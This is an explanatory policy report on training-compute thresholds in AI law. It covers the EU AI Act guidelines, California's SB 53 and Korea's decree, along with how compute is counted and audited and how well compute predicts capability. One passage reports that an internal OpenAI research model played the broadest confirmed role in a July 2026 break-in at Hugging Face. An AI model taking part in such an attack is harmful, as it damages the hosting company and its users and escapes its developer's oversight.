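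### Export licences and a Korean decree

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Department of Commerce issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted models whose weights were already public and any closed model less capable than the best public one. The control would therefore have loosened whenever a company published the weights of a stronger model, without any action by officials. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

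South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of very large systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to monitor and respond to safety incidents. A presidential decree, rather than the act itself, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, so the government can change the number without passing a new law. To be covered, a system must also meet criteria that the science ministry sets according to the state of the technology and the level of risk. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

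## How is training compute counted, and can anyone check it?

Under every law that uses a compute threshold, the developer counts the training compute. It can calculate the total from the model's design or from the chips that trained it, and the law has to specify which computation to include. Regulators and outside researchers can check only some of the result.

### Two ways to count

A developer that knows a model's design can calculate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If this formula does not fit the design, the developer calculates the operations in one pass through the model and multiplies by the number of passes.

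The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they run, and H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips reach. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50 per cent.

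Suppose a developer runs 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days, or about 2.59 million seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, the total is:

10,000 × (2.59 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is just over the European threshold. The same chips would perform 7.7 × 10^24 operations at 30 per cent utilisation, which is below the threshold, and 1.28 × 10^25 at 50 per cent. The model crosses the threshold at about 39 per cent. The developer can measure its own utilisation, but an outsider who knows only the number of chips and the dates has to guess, and any guess in the normal range is plausible.

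The outsider also needs to know the number format, because chips work faster on shorter numbers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) takes the peak speed of an Nvidia H800 to be 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,513 trillion with 8-bit ones. The EU counts both kinds of operation equally, so at the same utilisation, a developer using 8-bit numbers would reach 10^25 operations in about two-thirds of the time needed with 16-bit numbers.

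### What the European guidelines count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should count training compute under the AI Act. The Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A developer first has to decide whether its model is general-purpose. The Commission's indicator is training compute above 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate text, speech, or images or video from text. This indicator has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets it, but the Commission does not consider the model general-purpose because it does a single task.

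In April 2025, the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) had proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP instead. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The consultation's four examples included two models with about a billion parameters, which took only 3 × 10^21 and 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train. The Commission later decided that models trained by universities and non-profits purely for research were unrepresentative. The eight examples in the final guidelines range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so choosing different examples raised the threshold tenfold.

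For the 10^23 indicator, a developer counts only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, the Act refers to the cumulative amount of computation, so the developer should generally count everything that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes pre-training (the large first run on a huge body of data), later training such as fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model has produced).

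The compute used to generate synthetic data counts even if the developer throws the data away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, since it needed them all to find those 10. The compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data does not count, because developers may be unable to tell that data apart from other public data.

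If a developer merges the parameters of several models, it adds up the compute that went into each. For example, two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP are each below the threshold, but the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

Developers may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler thought the exact measurement method was not critical, because training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, 30 per cent is little more than two months' growth. An error of that size can change the status only of models near the threshold.

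### Notifying before training starts

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate the cumulative total before pre-training begins, since they have to plan their compute by then. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks start then, before there is a finished model to test. The notification must explain how the developer reached the estimate and give it to two significant figures, which is more precise than a 30 per cent margin justifies.

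Under the AI Office's April draft, developers would have estimated only pre-training compute in advance, which the office said was still the vast majority of the total.

A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting. The Commission treats everything a model's developer does to it after pre-training as part of the model's life, so further training can take it over the threshold even after release. A developer might dispute counting training done after release, because the Act's preamble refers to methods for improving a model "prior to deployment".

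### Changing someone else's model

A company that modifies another company's model may take on duties of its own. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold that puts a new model in the stricter tier.

If the company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other model. A company modifying a very large model may therefore have duties sooner if the original developer has kept that figure secret.

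The European Commission set its threshold for modifications at a third of the original model's training compute, rather than a fixed amount, because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach that threshold. California's SB 1047 instead used a fixed figure for fine-tuning.

The April draft also used fixed figures, and it had a second test for companies whose modifications pushed a model past 10^25. The final guidelines omit that test. Two companies could therefore together take a model past 10^25 without either having the stricter duties, if the second company's share was small enough. The Commission could still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but it would first have to learn of it.

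### California's single sentence

SB 53 has one sentence on how to count training compute. The law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), says the total includes compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a score for each attempt determines how its parameters change.

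California's SB 53 names reinforcement learning in its sentence on counting compute, whereas in Europe it comes under the general rule. The SB 53 sentence does not mention synthetic data or a margin of error, so developers have to decide how to handle both. It counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, while the AI Act refers only to floating-point operations. This makes little difference at present because most AI training uses floating-point arithmetic.

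SB 53 has no one-third rule either. Under the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the threshold applies to the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so the law seems not to cover a company that makes small changes to someone else's frontier model.

### What should the total include?

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pre-training compute. They wrote that scaling laws describe the effect of pre-training compute, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to it. The most they knew of for a large model was 14 per cent. Developers also fine-tune models so often that recounting the compute each time would be impractical. But they cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a much bigger part of training, so leaving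 it out would now be harder to justify.

Reinforcement learning is awkward to count, though, because much of the computation goes into generating the model's attempts, and chips work less efficiently on these than in pre-training. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training on H800s. For reinforcement learning, they give 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. An outsider who knew the chip-hours could therefore only roughly estimate the number of operations. The European guidelines do not specifically mention the attempts, but the compute used to generate them probably counts, for the same reason that compute for discarded synthetic data does. The guidelines exclude the training of separate models that score the attempts.

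Failed experiments could make an even larger difference. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent. If OpenAI had to include all its other research in the totals for its released models, those totals might rise nearly tenfold. The increase would probably be smaller, because these are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

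The EU does not count compute used for experiments that contribute only knowledge. This seems sensible, since one experiment may help with several models and there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that developers should count all the computation they use to produce a system, with exceptions for free public resources and for work that only reduces risks to society.

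| Computation | European guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that only makes a model safer | Count | Leave out, with a justification |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Count | Count |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Leave out | Count, unless the teacher is openly available |
| Earlier training of merged or reused models | Count | Count, unless they are openly available |
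| Failed experiments | Leave out | Count, though basic research is a grey area |
| Safety testing | Leave out | Leave out, with a justification |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Leave out | Count |

### The teacher's compute

Distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, exposes the biggest gap in the European total. The developer counts the compute that the teacher uses to write private training data, but not the compute that went into training the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters writes 1 trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter for each token. A student with 20 billion parameters then trains on those tokens and 9 trillion others:

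- Writing the data: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP
- Training the student: 6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The student model's training compute totals 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the European threshold. If the teacher model took as much compute to train as Llama 3 405B, counting that compute too would raise the total to 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Casper and colleagues warn that a threshold may have little effect if developers can leave out the compute used to train a teacher, meaning a model that the new one learns from. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget excludes the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which it partly learned. They read the April draft as counting teachers' training compute, but the final guidelines explicitly exclude it.

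Lawyers have found the final version confusing too. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, tells readers to include the original model's compute when they distil it. This contradicts the list of exclusions but has some basis in the guidelines, which treat a developer's later work on its own model as part of the same model and mention distillation as one technique that makes models hard to separate. A developer that distils its own systemic-risk model may therefore still have the stricter duties for the smaller version.

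That argument does not apply to a company that distils someone else's model. It may not know how much compute went into training the original model, and it may not have the owner's permission to distil it. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models.

### Lowering the total on paper

An AI developer might get below a compute threshold just by changing how it counts compute, whereas chip companies had to redesign their products to get below the American export limits. For example, the developer could class some work as research, assign it to a different model or partner, or choose a low estimate.

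The EU tries to prevent this with a broad definition of a model and a general rule that covers techniques it has not listed. It also requires developers to document their assumptions. Casper and colleagues would also require an itemised report that an auditor could check, showing the calculation for each activity and the reason for each exclusion. They would treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. They accept that such reports would add to developers' work and might expose sensitive information.

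They also propose separate thresholds for compute and cost, and crossing either would trigger the law. Synthetic data takes a lot of compute but is cheap, while data written by people is expensive but takes no compute, so a developer that avoided one threshold might still cross the other. Under SB 1047, a new model had to exceed both thresholds, which made the law easier to avoid.

### Who can check?

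The Commission can demand information from developers, evaluate their models, and require them to change a model or withdraw it from the market. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers, including those that fail to notify it, up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers help most when the Commission already suspects a problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime has an independent technical way to confirm that a reported total is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run.

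Companies that rent out chips could provide some of the missing evidence. President Biden's executive order required them to report computing clusters that had fast internal connections and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that speed would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days.

Rental records are better at ruling out a large training run than at proving one. Performing 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers in 30 days takes about 3,900 H100s even at full speed, so a customer that rented half that many could not have done it in that time. If a customer rented 10,000, the records alone would not show whether it trained one large model, trained several small ones or ran finished models for users. If a developer owns its chips, there may be no rental records to check.

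Outside researchers have even less to go on. Epoch AI uses a developer's published total if there is one. Otherwise it prefers to count operations from the design, and it uses the hardware method if it knows too little about the design. It labels its estimates by how far off they may be, with a 90 per cent chance that the true value is within the stated range:

| Epoch AI's label | Possible error | Range for an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
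|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 6.7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 6.5 × 10^23 to 6.2 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI gives its estimate of GPT-4's training compute, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as an example of a speculative estimate, because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of training. The range around that estimate runs from well below the European threshold to well above the American one. The "speculative" label may overstate the uncertainty about compute, since it reflects whichever of a model's compute, parameters and training data is least certain.

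If almost nothing is known about how a model was trained, Epoch AI can estimate the model's training compute from its test scores. It plots scores against compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the amount that matches the model's scores. This works best for models trained with similar methods. A distilled model with high scores would appear to have used more compute than it did. Epoch AI warns researchers not to use these estimates to study how compute affects performance, since the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

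Some recent closed models have no public figure for training compute. In a 2026 table from Epoch AI, the compute entry for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, released that May, is blank and marked "Unverified".

Outsiders may not know that a model exists if its developer uses it only internally. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may still apply to such models. She cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported that an internal research model had played the broadest confirmed role in the attack.

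## How well does training compute indicate what a model can do?

Even a perfectly accurate count of operations measures only how much arithmetic went into a model. When legislators chose their thresholds in 2023, that seemed a fairly reliable guide to the model's abilities. Researchers debated the link in 2024, and later evidence has mostly supported those who doubted it, but nobody has yet found a better measure to use before a training run.

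### From operations to ability

The case for compute starts with scaling laws. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain however long training lasted, because nobody can predict text perfectly. For Gopher and Chinchilla, which took almost the same compute to train, the formula gives losses of 1.99 and 1.94. Chinchilla does better because DeepMind divided the compute more sensibly between parameters and text. With ten times Chinchilla's compute, and the increase split evenly between parameters and text, the loss would fall to about 1.87.

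More compute lowers the loss quite predictably, as long as the developer keeps the same training method and the same kind of text. Predicting a model's abilities from its loss is much harder. Nobody can tell from a fall of 0.07 in loss whether a model has learned to write malicious software.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported the losses of three models on a private collection of code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses are in the usual units, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37 to 40 to 47 per cent. Pachocki considers loss the key measure of progress, but he stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

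### The argument in 2024

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. Her main evidence was that small models kept overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best score for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

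Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but took only about five times as much compute to train, because Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with Falcon's 3.5 trillion. The usual formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama 3 8B. A regulator who used compute to rank the two by capability would still have put them in the wrong order.

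Hooker also pointed out that safety training can make a model much less dangerous while adding very little to its compute total. She saw no scientific basis for setting a threshold at 10^25, 10^26 or any other number, because researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities emerge at which scale.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the role of a threshold, which they saw as only a first filter. They accepted that some models below a threshold would be dangerous, but thought other laws could partly deal with those. They also expected better training methods to gradually weaken the link between compute and ability, giving regulators time to adjust.

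Their case for using compute as a first filter was reasonable on the evidence available in 2024. The small models Hooker cited had overtaken older large ones, but none came close to GPT-4. A threshold can still work when compute misranks many weak models, as long as the strongest models are all above it, so their case depended mainly on whether that would remain true.

### The same ability for less compute

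Algorithmic efficiency has improved quickly, but estimates of the rate differ widely. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law that allowed for improvement over time to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold improvement each year. Because they measured loss, their estimate leaves out most of what developers do after pre-training.

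In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the rate of progress at about sixfold a year, using a scale that combines many tests of ability. The data were compatible with anything from no progress to fiftyfold progress a year.

The same month, the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for international limits on AI, estimated that "catch-up" progress, the fall in the training compute needed to match an ability that some model already has, is 16- to 60-fold a year. The team grouped models by test score and tracked how the lowest training compute in each group fell over time. This method counts distillation, reinforcement learning and preparation for particular tests as efficiency, so it should give a higher figure than a method based on loss.

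The differences matter a lot to a regulator. If an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, then a year from now it would take about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP at the rate Ho and colleagues found, but between 1.7 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 at MIRI's.

Efficiency also varies between developers, so two companies can use the same amount of compute and produce models with very different capabilities. Newer models are not always more efficient. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, with two families of models from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Gopher reached the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, with roughly a tenth of the compute. None of the developers used distillation, and DeepMind's paper describes no technique that obviously explains the gap, though better training data may be part of the reason.

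DeepSeek-V3 was a harder test for the European threshold. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives it 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's reported training compute is a third of the European threshold of 10^25 operations and less than a tenth of the compute for Llama 3 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored 88.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad general-knowledge exam, and Llama scored 88.6. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, V3 scored 90.2 per cent and Llama 73.8. DeepSeek chose the tests, and V3's compute total leaves out the training of R1, a model whose outputs were used to train V3. Even so, V3 was close to the best models of its day and well below the threshold.

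The change was less gradual than Heim and Koessler had expected. But one comparison between two companies can't establish a trend, because it mixes progress over time with differences in the companies' skill and training data.

### More ability from a little extra training

Pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, according to *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and staff from Google DeepMind. Developers then began using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length before answering. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that nearly every major AI regulation, in force or in draft, still relied on the assumption that larger pre-training runs were the main source of new capability.

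Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on difficult science questions and 50 per cent on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77 and 95 per cent. The extra training for o1 probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Epoch AI thinks the scores would barely have changed if OpenAI had spent that compute on more pre-training instead. Because o1 also reasons for longer when it answers a question, training alone did not produce the whole gain.

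DeepSeek disclosed more about its training. It applied reinforcement learning to the pre-trained version of V3, and the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved its score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that this took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Adding a fifth to V3's total gives about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, still less than half the European threshold.

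The best models have also improved faster since developers adopted these methods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the top score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The timing is consistent with reinforcement learning being the cause but does not prove it.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025 to a disappointed reception. That summer it released GPT-5, a stronger model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 took less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. Any threshold between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 and exempted GPT-5.

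This may have been a temporary reversal. Continuing the old trend would have meant pre-training GPT-5 with about 10^27 FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that such a run would need at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total and needed many of them to serve customers. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, published a broader comparison on 4 December 2026. The table uses his figures as reported by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The ability score is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

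| Model | Pre-training loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so losses can be compared only within each company. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan used these figures to argue against Pachocki's proposal for a shared limit based on loss. They are equally strong evidence against pre-training compute as an indicator of capability, because its main effect is to lower the loss.

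The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work done after pre-training. The loss then fell steeply in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. Pre-training has therefore become important again, but compute is only part of the explanation.

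Legislators could account for better pre-training by updating the compute threshold from time to time. Epoch AI argues that this won't be enough when the mix of training methods keeps changing, because an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add far more ability than one spent on pre-training. A law that counts total operations gives both kinds equal weight. No one yet knows how to weight them, and the right weights may depend on how good the pre-trained model already is.

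### Ability from outside the training run

A trained model can also do more if its user uses more compute to run it. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a 500-token answer takes about 10^14 FLOP. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, that takes another 4 × 10^15 FLOP, or 40 times as much as the answer. The reasoning may make the answer much better without changing the training compute.

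A regulator who looks only at training compute would also miss what a model can do with tools or with information that users supply. Anthropic's Claude Code lets a model use external tools and databases, which makes it a far more capable programmer without further training. Hooker adds that some models accept whole books as input, so a user could supply sensitive biological information that was never in the training data.

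Training compute still matters, because these methods work best on a strong model. Reasoning training in particular depends on good pre-training. But a developer can no longer tell from training compute alone how capable its model will be when other people use it.

Distillation also makes training compute a weaker proxy for capability, because it gives a small model some of the benefit of a large model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance but took about 3 per cent as much compute to train.

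Developers have a strong commercial reason to use large models to improve smaller ones. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reported a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus, which it had announced but not released, and was using it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet. A company that can transfer most of a large model's ability to a cheaper one has little reason to sell the large one. If SemiAnalysis was right, much of the compute behind Sonnet went into a model that the public never used.

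### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train his company's models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them much less. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says he also blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

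If McCandlish is right, the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP failed to cover some of the strongest models in 2024. His statement is weaker evidence against the European threshold of 10^25, since a model can be well below 10^26 and still above 10^25. According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects that a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run.

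The disclosure has serious limits as evidence. McCandlish did not give totals for individual models or fully explain how Anthropic counts. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, reports that he later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. It is still unclear whether the figure includes synthetic data or the training of teacher models. No outside auditor has confirmed the claim.

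"Most" also allows important exceptions. Replying to backslashN, the forum writer Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may well have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. In an earlier post, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, he had guessed 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for one of the largest models of 2026, probably Mythos 5. McCandlish's statement does not rule that out, but it did lead Nesov to lower his estimates for several of Anthropic's Opus models, including one of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

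Anthropic also has a stake in the argument. It has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, and the disclosure supports that position and makes the company look efficient. But McCandlish said that publishing the information hurt Anthropic competitively and that a lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. His claim deserves some weight for that reason, but it is still a company's statement about its own models.

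An earlier disclosure makes it more believable. The programmer Simon Willison quoted a note from the business professor Ethan Mollick about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Mollick said Anthropic had told him that the model would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. That fits Clark's estimate of $104 million for a run of 10^26 operations. Anthropic also told Mollick that its future models would be much bigger. By McCandlish's account, most of those released in 2026 were still below 10^26.

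### What a developer can know before training

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this evidence and still argue that regulators have little else to use before training begins. Capability tests can't be run until a model exists, and Heim and Koessler point out that the number of users, another possible measure, is unknown until after release. Epoch AI adds that compute totals are comparable between companies.

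Regulators would have difficulty using loss in place of compute. A developer can use scaling laws and small trial runs to forecast a planned model's loss, but the forecast applies only to its own data and methods, so regulators could not compare it directly with another company's figure. Kaplan adds that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers do not pay for a low loss. Cutting compute, by contrast, usually weakens the model.

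The defenders of compute thresholds are right about precautions that have to start before a model exists, such as protecting its weights from theft. Their argument for using compute alone is much weaker once training is over, because the developer can then test the model. Tests can show that a harmless model above the threshold needs no further safeguards, but a dangerous model below it may never be tested, because the law does not require anyone to examine it.

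The AI Act lets the European Commission designate such a model if it learns what the model can do. California's SB 53 has no equivalent, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model under that law, even if tests show it is the most capable in the world.

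## Should a compute threshold rise or fall over time?

As the largest training runs grow, a fixed compute threshold covers more models that are no longer among the most advanced. It also misses more models with the capabilities that originally worried legislators as training methods improve. Regulators will want to raise the threshold if they aim to cover only the most advanced models, and lower it if they aim to cover models with a fixed level of capability.

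### Two answers from one starting point

Suppose a legislature had set its threshold in March 2023 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a threshold that tracks them must rise 125-fold in three years:

2 × 10^25 × 5^3 = 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP

If the law should instead cover every model that can do what GPT-4 could, the threshold must fall as training methods improve. If they improve threefold each year, the threshold must fall 27-fold over three years. If they improve sixfold each year, as Epoch AI estimated in late 2025, it must fall 216-fold over the same period.

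| Date | Tracking the largest runs (5× a year) | Fixed capability (3× a year) | Fixed capability (6× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| March 2024 | 1 × 10^26 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| March 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^23 |
| March 2026 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 7.4 × 10^23 | 9.3 × 10^22 |

After three years the two aims call for thresholds at least 3,000 times apart, so no single number can serve both.

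The fixed-capability thresholds soon reach small developers. At the prices that Heim and Koessler gave for 2024, a training run of 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP would cost about $500,000 and one of 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP about $65,000. The smaller run is below the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. Most of them were surely weaker than GPT-4. To catch every model with a given capability, a regulator has to set the threshold low enough to cover the most efficient developer, so the threshold also catches weaker models from developers who use the same compute less efficiently.

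### Checking the projections against real models

For almost two years, the upward projection worked well for the largest training run. It gives about 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP for February 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released that month, took 4.6 × 10^26. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released the same month, took 6.4 × 10^25, about three times as much as GPT-4. OpenAI's largest known run had therefore grown about 1.8-fold a year, far less than the projected fivefold.

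By March 2026 the projection had reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, more than five times the estimate for Grok-3. No developer is publicly known to have used that much compute to train a model. Vladimir Nesov guesses that one of the largest models of 2026 took about half the projected amount, and Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP. A threshold that had risen with the projection might have covered no model, even though some of the models below it were among the most capable in the world. The projection assumes that the largest runs keep growing at the old rate and that the largest runs produce the most capable models, but the second assumption had already failed by 2025.

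The downward projection has held up better, though the evidence is thin because it comes from one model. At a threefold improvement each year, matching GPT-4 should have taken about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2024. DeepSeek-V3, released that month, took a reported 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and was well ahead of the original GPT-4, so merely matching GPT-4 would probably have taken less than that.

### How many models are above each threshold?

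Legislators could also leave the threshold alone and accept that it will cover more models. Whether a regulator can cope depends on how many.

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. Trade websites have given figures of both 12 and more than 30, and the lower figure may be a count of companies rather than models.

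The count of 33 is itself uncertain. Epoch AI has no numerical estimate of training compute for eight of the models and included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. Six others are estimated at between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so a small error could put them below the threshold. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that it thinks are below 10^25 but could be above it.

For many closed models, Epoch AI infers training compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly placed the model above the European threshold.

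The most detailed forecast comes from Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They first projected how much compute the world would use for AI. Their historical data showed training compute growing 6.3-fold a year, while another forecast put growth in compute for all AI work at 3.4-fold. They used a weighted average of about 4.1-fold, giving the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one. They then assumed that 40 per cent of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

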